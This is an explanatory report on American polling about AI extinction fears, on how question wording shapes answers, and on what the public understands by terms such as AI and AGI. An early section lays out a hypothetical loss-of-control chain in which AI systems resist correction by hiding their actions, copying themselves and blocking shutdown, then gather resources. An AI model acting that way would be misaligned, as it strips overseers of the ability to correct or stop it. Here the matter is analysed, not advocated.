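# Public fear of AI extinction and why it often comes without an explanation of the cause

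## What AI extinction risk means and what a causal account would contain

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to the death of every human. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI developers have argued about it for decades. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks public awareness of the danger, got a different picture when it asked 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Only 24% named AI in December 2025, and 34% did in a later wave in 2026.

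Quinnipiac asked people how they feel about AI in relation to human survival, while the Observatory asked an open question that didn't mention AI, so respondents had to think of it themselves. Subtracting one figure from the other is therefore meaningless, because a person can dread AI and still list nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid. Respondents to the open question also weren't asked for an explanation, so someone who wrote "AI" named a cause without saying how it would lead to extinction.

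Fearing AI extinction, thinking it likely and being able to explain how it would happen are separate states, and a person can be in one without the others. Someone who puts the chance at 5% may be very frightened, and reasonably so, given the stakes. Another person may think extinction likely because trusted scientists do, without knowing how it would happen. A sceptical engineer may be able to recite the whole argument and believe none of it. Polls show the difference between fear and belief. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called AI extinction likely in mid-2026, far fewer than the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned. Surveys usually don't ask people to explain the cause. Even Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, who asked a Harvard audience separately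 about probability, confidence and priority, did not ask how the disaster would happen.

### Extinction, existential risk and disempowerment

Extinction means that nobody is left. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that warns against building superhuman AI with current methods. He told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he has in mind "the last human drawing the last breath". A plague that killed nine people in ten would be terrible, but it would not be extinction, because some 830 million people would still be alive.

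Experts use the wider term existential risk, which covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose power over their own future. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, an explainer in the Hindustan Times, describes two forms of disempowerment. People might gradually cede decisions to machines until they no longer understand their own destiny, or AI systems might keep people roughly as people keep pets. Disempowerment could also happen more slowly, without any machine rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), attributes the risk to many social systems that each drift away from human influence and interact as they do so.

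The informal term p(doom), a person's stated probability of disaster from AI, blurs these distinctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Some of the variation in estimates may therefore come from different definitions.

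Estimates of AI risk vary considerably depending on whether people are asked about extinction or catastrophe. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* summarises a forecasting study that asked about each separately. AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of the century and a 3% chance of extinction. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 2.1% and 0.38%. Both groups considered catastrophe at least four times as likely as extinction.

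### Two routes to extinction

Experts worry mostly about loss of control, in which AI systems act on their own goals and people can no longer stop them, and misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do catastrophic harm.

Misuse is easier to understand than loss of control because a person is responsible for the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared a range of such definitions and found no common one. None of these definitions requires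 anyone to die, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) states that even an irreversible loss of control will not always end in extinction. An explanation of extinction therefore also has to show how loss of control would lead to it.

A causal account is a chain of steps from AI development to the feared outcome, and a listener can question each step separately. For loss of control, the chain needs at least five steps.

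1. AI systems become highly capable, so that people cannot easily outmatch them at planning, persuasion, hacking or science.
2. They pursue goals that differ from what their makers or users intended, a mismatch called misalignment. In the stock thought experiment, a machine told to maximise paper clip production sets about turning all matter into paper clips.
3. They resist correction. They hide what they are doing, copy themselves elsewhere or otherwise prevent people from shutting them down or changing their goals.
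4. They gain means to act in the world, such as money, computers, laboratories, weapons or people willing to follow their instructions.
5. People cannot recover. The harm reaches everyone before anyone can halt or reverse it.

The *International AI Safety Report* names three conditions for loss of control: capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and an environment that offers the opportunity. Capability is step 1, propensity covers steps 2 and 3, and opportunity belongs to step 4. Step 5 turns loss of control into extinction, and it requires a reason why a system with odd goals would leave nobody alive. The usual reason is competition for resources, not malice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that people are made of useful atoms and depend on many more resources nearby. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,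 who wrote that most goals could use resources people now rely on.

Misuse needs a different chain.

1. AI gives someone a destructive ability that they lacked before, for instance the ability to design a new virus.
2. A person or group with access to the AI wants to cause mass death.
3. The safeguards fail: the AI does not refuse, its developer does not notice, and the authorities do not intervene in time.
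4. The attackers turn the design into a working weapon and release it.
5. The harm outruns every defence and reaches everyone, including people in remote places and the attackers themselves.

Here too, the last step is the hardest. A story that stops at step 4 describes a catastrophe, possibly an immense one, that some people survive.

These chains are templates, and a good account may depart from them. Step 4 of the loss-of-control chain may happen because people hand power over, rather than because AI seizes it. David Krueger, who runs the AI risk non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that this is already happening as AI automates more of the economy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without AI gaining it, if AI disrupts human affairs badly enough. An account of that kind would need different links in place of steps 3 and 4, but this wouldn't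 make it a worse account.

Setting out the steps also shows where people disagree. The probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If each of five steps had an 80% chance, the chain would have a probability of about 33%. Someone who accepted the first four figures but gave the last step only 5% would arrive at about 2%. Their p(doom) figures alone would not show that these two people disagree only about the last step. This calculation covers just one route to extinction. Other routes add to the total, so an unlikely step in one route does not show that the overall risk is small.

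### Full account, partial account, none

An explanation counts as a full account if it fills in every step, in an order that makes sense, and ends with everyone's death. It can be as short as one sentence, such as "AI gets smarter than us, wants something we didn't ask for, stops us switching it off, gets hold of laboratories and releases a disease nobody survives."

A partial account gives at least one step between AI and extinction but omits others. For example, "It will be cleverer than us and we won't be able to turn it off" covers capability and resistance, but not why the machine would do harm, how it would do it, or why nobody would survive. "Terrorists will use it to make a virus" is a partial account of misuse.

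A person gives no causal account when they name AI and the outcome but nothing that connects them. Examples are "AI will wipe us out", "the robots will take over", "it's scary" and "the experts say so". The last may be a good reason to believe that extinction will happen, but it doesn't explain how.

The yardstick measures only how complete an account is. A complete account may be false at every step, and a person with no account may still be right. The yardstick is also deliberately lenient, since an account needs no technical vocabulary or probabilities, only links that someone else could dispute.

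### What AI researchers have said

The best-known expert warning contains no causal account by this standard. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The statement was deliberately short. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up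 discussion. A sentence that hundreds of people can sign is unlikely to include a mechanism, because they would start to disagree about it.

Later the same year, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Random subsets each answered one of three versions of the extinction question.

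| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment, so none gives a probability that everyone dies. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Any disaster that follows from an inability to control AI also follows from AI advances, so the loss-of-control version cannot be more probable than the version about AI advances, yet researchers who saw it gave higher figures. The gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, and the 2022 survey produced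 the same two medians. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely, even to specialists.

Public statements tend to omit these qualifications. In November 2026, MIRI's Aaron Scher told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view in the AI Impacts survey was something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". In the 2023 results, only the loss-of-control wording produced a median of 10%, and that wording includes futures in which people survive.

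Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part and doubted that most respondents were doing careful risk analysis. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers regard existential risk as a concern. The survey is decent evidence that worry was widespread among the 15% of invited researchers who answered, but poor evidence that they had a chain of steps in mind. Respondents doubted one possible step in such a chain, that AI systems would take actions to gain power. Of eleven traits that leading systems might have by 2043,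 it was the only one whose median rating fell below an even chance.

Newer surveys are mostly about outcomes milder than extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In May and June 2026, the median AI expert on its panel put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower in this study. According to the University of Queensland's account of it (2026), the threshold was a million deaths (about one person in 8,300), $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

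Surveys of researchers' general level of worry also conflict. Karanam concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers are not concerned, based on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 of them. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. The Cybernews sample is small, and "major risk" is vague.

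*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Yet in the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of the researchers asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

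## How many people fear AI extinction, and how the question shapes the answer

A prompted question names AI as a possible cause of extinction before asking people about it. Polls with prompted questions have found that anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of Americans are worried. Much of that range comes from differences in what the questions ask people to judge.

Four recent polls show how widely the answers vary. One is Quinnipiac's. The London firm Public First ran another for the news outlet Politico, which is summarised in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked adults to rate a series of predictions about AI, and Jain reported on a poll of voters for the magazine The Argument.

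| Poll | Date | Sample | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat (73%) |
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate (63%) |
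| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat (53% after rounding) |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

### Concern, risk and likelihood

Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank that ran its own AI surveys, pointed out that people may take a poll question about "concern" to be about how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture. Two people who both put the chance of AI extinction at 1% can therefore give opposite answers if one is thinking about how bad extinction would be and the other about how unlikely it is. Quinnipiac's question also sets a low bar, because people can worry that AI could potentially threaten human survival without expecting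 humanity to die out.

The same people can give different answers when asked how likely a cause of extinction is and how much it concerns them. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about nine possible causes. Some 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 42% were concerned about it, presumably because some believers do not dread the end of the world. For AI the two figures were close, at 44% likely and 46% concerned, but AI ranked fifth of the nine causes by concern and seventh by likelihood.

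The word "risk" combines how likely an event is with how much is at stake. Most people would call a 5% chance of rain a small risk and a 5% chance of a plane crash an enormous one. Politico's top answer, "almost certain", clearly refers to probability, but "significant" and "moderate" could also reflect the stakes. The 46% who chose one of those two may therefore include people who put the chance of disaster below 10%.

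Questions that use the word "likely" come closest to measuring what people believe, but their results also vary. Yahoo/YouGov's 53% and The Argument's 27% are 26 points apart, while Quinnipiac's result for "concerned" and Politico's for "risk" are only ten points apart. The Argument polled registered voters rather than all adults, seven months after Yahoo/YouGov. It also asked about extinction, while Yahoo/YouGov used the phrase "destroy humanity", which respondents might take to include the ruin of civilisation. Yahoo/YouGov set no deadline, and its results show no "not sure" answers to this question. On the previous question, about AI's overall effect on humanity, 13% were not sure. If the same share had been unsure here, drawn proportionally from both sides, the 53% would have been 46%.

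The time frame in a survey question greatly affects the answers. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in the same month as YouGov, and comparing the two surveys shows how much the answers change with the question.

| Question, April 2023 | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, no deadline (YouGov) | 44% |
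| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | 22% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | 9% |
| AI is the single most likely cause of extinction (Rethink Priorities) | 4% |

Any of these results could have made an accurate headline. They are compatible because a person can be concerned about AI, think it quite likely to end humanity eventually, doubt that it will do so by 2073, and still consider nuclear war the greater danger (42% picked nuclear war as the most likely cause). People who express concern in a poll also don't necessarily worry in daily life. In the same Rethink Priorities survey, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all day to day about the negative effects of AI of any kind.

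### YouGov's repeated question, 2023 to 2026

Comparing different polls is a poor way to find a trend, but YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". If the wording inflates the answer by the same amount each time, the change from year to year is still informative.

In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. YouGov (2023) put the same question to 1,989 adults that November, and 43% were concerned, assuming the five results (18%, 25%, 24%, 23% and 11%) follow the usual order from very concerned to not sure. Concern then fell to 36% in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults in late November and early December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

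The ten-point drop between spring 2023 and late 2024 is too large to be sampling error. The recovery is less certain. The June 2025 survey had a margin of error of about four points. If the March survey's margin was similar, the margin on the difference is about 5.7 points, just below the observed rise of six.

Americans' general concern about AI held steady while their worry about extinction fell and recovered, so there is no sign that the dip came from people warming to AI. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asks each year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited as 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. A likely reason for the dip in worry about extinction is that the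 subject was in the news in spring 2023, when technology leaders called for a pause in AI development, and less so afterwards, but the polls don't test this.

By September 2026, liberals and conservatives had come to differ in how much they worried about AI extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

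Pew's data show a similar rise on the left but a fall on the right. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found that the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026. Among conservative Republicans, it fell by 14 points. These opposite changes are why Pew's total looks so flat. YouGov's conservatives and Pew's conservative Republicans are not quite the same group, but together the two series suggest that the American right has become less worried about AI in everyday life, but not about extinction.

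Party loyalty may explain much of this lopsided shift. AI had become an issue in the midterm elections, and President Trump was dismissing warnings about existential risk. Better understanding of the danger seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the technology changed for everyone and conservatives had the same opportunity to learn how it might go wrong. Liberals may, however, have come across more explanations in the media they follow.

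The left-right split is also smaller among people with the strongest views. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, breaks down the Politico poll by 2024 vote. On both the left and the right, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. More people on the left (26%) than on the right (17%) gave the less extreme answer that there was a significant risk.

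In September 2026, before both of that month's polls in the first table, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and a colleague put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The 73% and 63% in the table may therefore be a peak. YouGov's series shows that concern can fall by a fifth in under two years.

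### How people arrive at an answer

Few people have a settled view on the probability of human extinction. When a pollster asks, they form one in a few seconds from whatever comes to mind, such as a news story, a film or the question they have just answered. Rethink Priorities warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions", opinions that exist only because someone asked. Small features of a survey can therefore have a large effect on the answers.

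**Agreement bias** is the tendency to say yes, or "likely", to almost any statement. Yahoo/YouGov's survey shows signs of it. In the survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Since the two figures add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. The two predictions can just about be reconciled, because a machine need not be smarter than people to escape their control, but it's doubtful that a quarter of the public had this in mind. The survey also found that 60% expected AI to help solve problems like cancer and climate change. Between 53% and 64% of respondents called each of the five predictions likely, whether it was hopeful or grim.

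But agreement bias can't explain all of the responses. Of the five statements, respondents agreed least with "AI will destroy humanity", so they were distinguishing between the statements to some extent.

The answer options matter at least as much. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to choose up to three causes of extinction from a list of eleven. Only 16% chose robots or AI, while 55% chose nuclear war. Seven weeks earlier, 43% had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. People can say they are concerned about every possible cause, but they could pick only three from the list. Alien invasion is the clearest case. In April 2023, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would end humanity, but only 2% picked alien invasion from the 2025 list.

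Asking people to choose among causes can reverse which party appears more worried. On the August 2025 list, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. But 56% of Democrats had used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for other causes. When YouGov asked in February and March 2026 how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, without asking them to choose among causes, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

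People also pick answers from a list that they would not have thought of themselves. In Britain, about 17% picked AI from a YouGov list in 2023, while Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% would name it unprompted in 2024.

A middle option changes results too. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. About two months later, Rethink Priorities offered finer gradations of good and harm, and found that 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and only 19% an even balance. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in two months. Monmouth had also described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made it seem more menacing.

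Question order is the objection that critics raised most loudly against YouGov's first extinction poll, in April 2023. Before reaching the extinction question, respondents had been asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then whether they supported a pause in AI development, in a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". That looks like a recipe for alarm. YouGov ran a second poll within days to find out whether it was, and changed several things:

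- It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction question.
- It asked about the end of humanity in general before mentioning any cause.
- It listed AI among nine causes, so that AI did not stand out.
- It let people answer that extinction from AI was "impossible", and did not ask those people how concerned they were.

One in ten respondents chose "impossible". Yet 46% of the whole sample were very or somewhat concerned, the same share as in the first poll. The split was 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% in the first poll.

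This is good evidence that the alarming lead-in did not create the concern. It is weaker evidence that order has no effect, because YouGov made several changes at once. Removing the talk of profound risks may have lowered concern while the new questions about the end of humanity raised it. To separate these effects, YouGov would have needed to randomly assign people to different versions, as it did for the question about a pause. Support for a pause was 57% with a bare question, 61% with the original wording and 60% when the question also gave the critics' side. With about 330 people in each group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

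Asking for a number instead of a word makes a larger difference. Rethink Priorities offered a scale of verbal labels in its April 2023 poll, and later reported that 66% of the public thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 adults for a percentage, and an estimated 13% gave zero. The two results are compatible if many people regard a chance of 1% or 2% as "not at all likely", as they reasonably could. But depending on which survey they cite, people could claim that nearly nine in ten Americans accept some risk of extinction or that two thirds dismiss it.

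### When a part seems likelier than the whole

In the June 2023 survey, Americans gave a median estimate of about 15% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 26%. In a study of lay beliefs about extinction, a different American sample gave a lower median, 5%, for extinction from all causes this century.

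Extinction from AI is one way for humanity to go extinct, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from all causes combined. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 15% must put the total chance at 15% or higher, so a total of 5% would be inconsistent. The total must be above 15% if anything else could also kill everyone. Suppose this person also gives a 5% chance of extinction from nuclear war and 5% from pandemics, and treats the three dangers as independent. The chance that humanity survives all three is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%, so the total chance of extinction is about 23%.

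The same logic applies to medians. If everyone in a group rated the risk from AI no higher than the risk from all causes, the group's median for AI could not exceed its median for all causes. So if one group had given medians of 15% for AI and 5% for all causes, some of its members would have contradicted themselves.

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains how this can happen. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, and its strength is the description's support, written *s*. The judged probability of a possibility A against its alternative B is then

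P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The important claim is about what happens when someone spells out what a general description contains. "Human extinction" silently includes AI, nuclear war, asteroids and the rest, but a person who reads those two words may think of none of them in particular. Naming the causes brings back evidence that the general phrase left out. In the theory's terms, the support for the whole is no greater than the supports for its parts added together, and it is often smaller:

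s(extinction) ≤ s(extinction from AI) + s(extinction from anything else).

Here is an example with invented numbers. "Human extinction this century" is abstract and brings little to mind, so its support is 5, against 95 for humanity surviving. The judged probability is 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%. "Extinction from AI" brings to mind films, news stories and warnings from famous scientists, so its support is 15, against 85 for AI not causing extinction. The judged probability is 15%. Extinction from AI is then judged three times as likely as extinction from any cause, even though AI is only one of the possible causes. The inequality still holds, since 5 is less than 15 plus any support for other causes.

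Support theory allows this result but doesn't require it. It usually predicts only that people's estimates for the separate causes will add up to more than their estimate for the whole. A single part that exceeds the whole is an extreme case, and it requires the part to be much more vivid than the whole. AI extinction is plausibly such a case.

The 15% and the 5% do not prove that it happened here, though, because they come from different samples and dates, and the surveys may have differed in other ways. A proper test would randomly split one sample, ask half about AI and half about all causes, and use the same deadline and scale for both.

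YouGov's second poll of April 2023 comes closer, because the same people answered both kinds of question. Before the survey mentioned any causes, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% were concerned that AI would cause it, and 66% that nuclear weapons would. The three-point gap for AI is within the margin of error, but the 23-point gap for nuclear weapons is not. At least 23% of the sample said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity after not reporting concern about humanity ending. YouGov concluded that mentioning a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers also gave higher estimates when the question mentioned loss of control.

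These results don't show which number is right. Naming AI in the question may inflate people's fear by making them picture the danger vividly, but the general question may understate it, because people forget dangers that they take seriously once reminded. A prompted poll measures how worried people are while they are thinking about AI extinction, which most people spend very little time doing.

### What the polls can show about understanding

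The prompted polls show that fear of AI extinction is widespread. YouGov's concern figure for the whole public stayed above a third even at its lowest, and it held up after an attempt to remove the most obvious bias. Other pollsters' results, from differently worded questions, support it. By September 2026, a majority of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The exact percentage is uncertain, but the polls would have to be very wrong for this to be a fringe belief.

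The closest any of these polls comes to asking how the harm would happen is asking whether humans or AI would cause it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults that same month, likewise found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others. The best-known expert warnings, by contrast, are mostly about loss of control. But respondents only had to choose a culprit the pollster had named, not explain how it would cause anyone's death. "Harm to humanity" may also mean fraud or unemployment to one person and extinction to another.

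Some results link fear with people using AI or saying they know a lot about it, but they don't establish that people who understand AI fear it more. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% among the public as a whole.

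Age is one reason for doubt. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned in April 2023 (60% against 30%). Young people are also far more likely to say they understand what AI is "a great deal" (34% of under-30s against 5% of over-65s in August 2025). But they were also more worried about extinction from several causes unrelated to computers, including asteroids and alien invasion. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race in early 2026, people who had worked in the technology industry were hardly more concerned than everyone else (43% against 41%).

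Using a chatbot every day teaches a person little about why an AI system might resist being switched off, and people who say they know a lot about AI may not actually know much.

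## What the public understands by the words of AI risk

A poll question works as intended only if respondents understand its words as the pollster does. Pollsters can fairly assume this for "nuclear war", but much less safely for "AI", "superintelligence" or "existential risk", which specialists use in particular senses and many people know only from headlines.

### AI

Experts use "AI" as a broad term that covers ordinary software. American law defines it as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Both a chatbot and a program that flags suspicious card payments meet this definition, which does not require consciousness.

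Public ideas of AI are more mixed. A pilot survey in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives direct evidence. The institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, asked 250 people online to define AI in their own words. It found four themes in their answers:

- AI mimics human intelligence and can do what people do.
- People create AI, which needs human input, programming and design.
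- AI is computation, such as machine learning and mathematical algorithms.
- AI is a sentient, autonomous entity.

The institute didn't report how many people gave each kind of answer, so the pilot shows that some people think of AI as sentient but doesn't show whether most do. The pilot also came before a series of experiments that began in July 2022, so it predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Talking to chatbots since then could have made the idea of a sentient AI either rarer or more common.

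The idea that AI is sentient can lead people to misjudge the danger, because loss of control doesn't require a conscious machine. A chess program plays to win without feeling anything, and a far more capable system could pursue a harmful goal in the same way. People who expect the trouble to start when a machine becomes conscious may therefore watch for the wrong sign, while those who are sure that machines can never be conscious may dismiss the whole subject. The word "autonomous" is closer to what experts worry about, which is systems that act without supervision.

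The pilot also tested whether a one-sentence definition would improve people's understanding of AI. Participants rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", then read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. Only 21% said that the definition had changed their understanding of AI, but participants' ratings improved on average, and the institute concluded that reading a definition is enough to improve understanding. That conclusion is too strong. Every participant read a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice.

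One of the two most effective definitions described AI as a computer process for finding patterns in a large amount of data. The other also mentioned patterns, and added that AI lacks human-like awareness or consciousness. Both made people less likely to mistakenly think of AI as sentient. But neither mentions systems that pursue goals or take actions, which is most of what a causal explanation of loss of control needs. A person who learned only one of these definitions would therefore find it harder to see how AI could threaten anyone's life.

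The institute had found similar confusion in an earlier interview study about AI in policing, child welfare and health care. Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues (2021) listed five obstacles to public discussion in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, the first being the lack of a clear understanding of what AI is and isn't. In a summary of the study, O’Shea, Conklin and colleagues (2021) wrote that people commonly either saw AI as virtuous and overlooked its biases, or assumed that technology was competing with people and working towards a takeover. The study wasn't about extinction, so people evidently bring up the takeover story even when discussing much more ordinary uses of AI.

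People attach some rough meaning to "AI". In a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly showed each person one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten technologies, such as Google Search and driverless cars, used it. The term clearly affected how often people picked every technology except social robots. On average, people who saw "automation" picked about one more technology than people who saw "AI", and those who saw "robotics" picked about half a technology fewer. Some people who saw "robotics" didn't pick the items with "robots" in their names. Zhang and Dafoe linked this to inattention, so strange survey answers don't always reflect what people believe.

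### AGI

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Researchers generally use it for AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, but they disagree about where the line falls. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of AI experts, instead defines it as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists.

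In its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute asked American adults when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive. It left the terms undefined to capture people's own understanding of them. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

Taken literally, these answers mean AGI by 2025 and superintelligence by 2028. In December 2023, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus, working from a written definition, expected AGI in August 2032. But the two groups may not have been forecasting the same thing. One AIMS respondent might take AGI to mean a chatbot that can discuss anything, and answer two years, while another might take it to mean a machine that can do every job, and answer twenty. These two could agree completely about what AI will be able to do in any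 given year and still give answers 18 years apart, because they are dating different events.

The median date people gave for AGI was three years earlier than the one for human-level AI, which suggests that many took AGI to mean something fairly modest rather than roughly human-level AI. They may have read "general" as "versatile", and ChatGPT, which had 100 million monthly users by February 2023, arguably fitted that description already.

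The identical medians for human-level AI and superintelligence are harder to interpret. Respondents may have expected machines to surpass human ability as soon as they reached it, as some researchers do. They may also have seen no difference between the two terms, or used "five years" to mean "fairly soon". The two-year forecast for AGI ended in 2025, and whether it was right depends on how AGI is defined.

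Forecasts can be inconsistent even when the terms are defined in writing. Metaculus had separate questions, each with its own definition, and together their forecasts implied that superintelligence would arrive about four years before AGI, although researchers normally treat AGI as the weaker of the two.

AIMS also found that 63% of respondents supported a ban on developing AGI "that is smarter than humans". This result is easier to interpret because the question described AGI, so a person could oppose machines smarter than people without having heard of the term.

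### Superintelligence and Executive Order 14434

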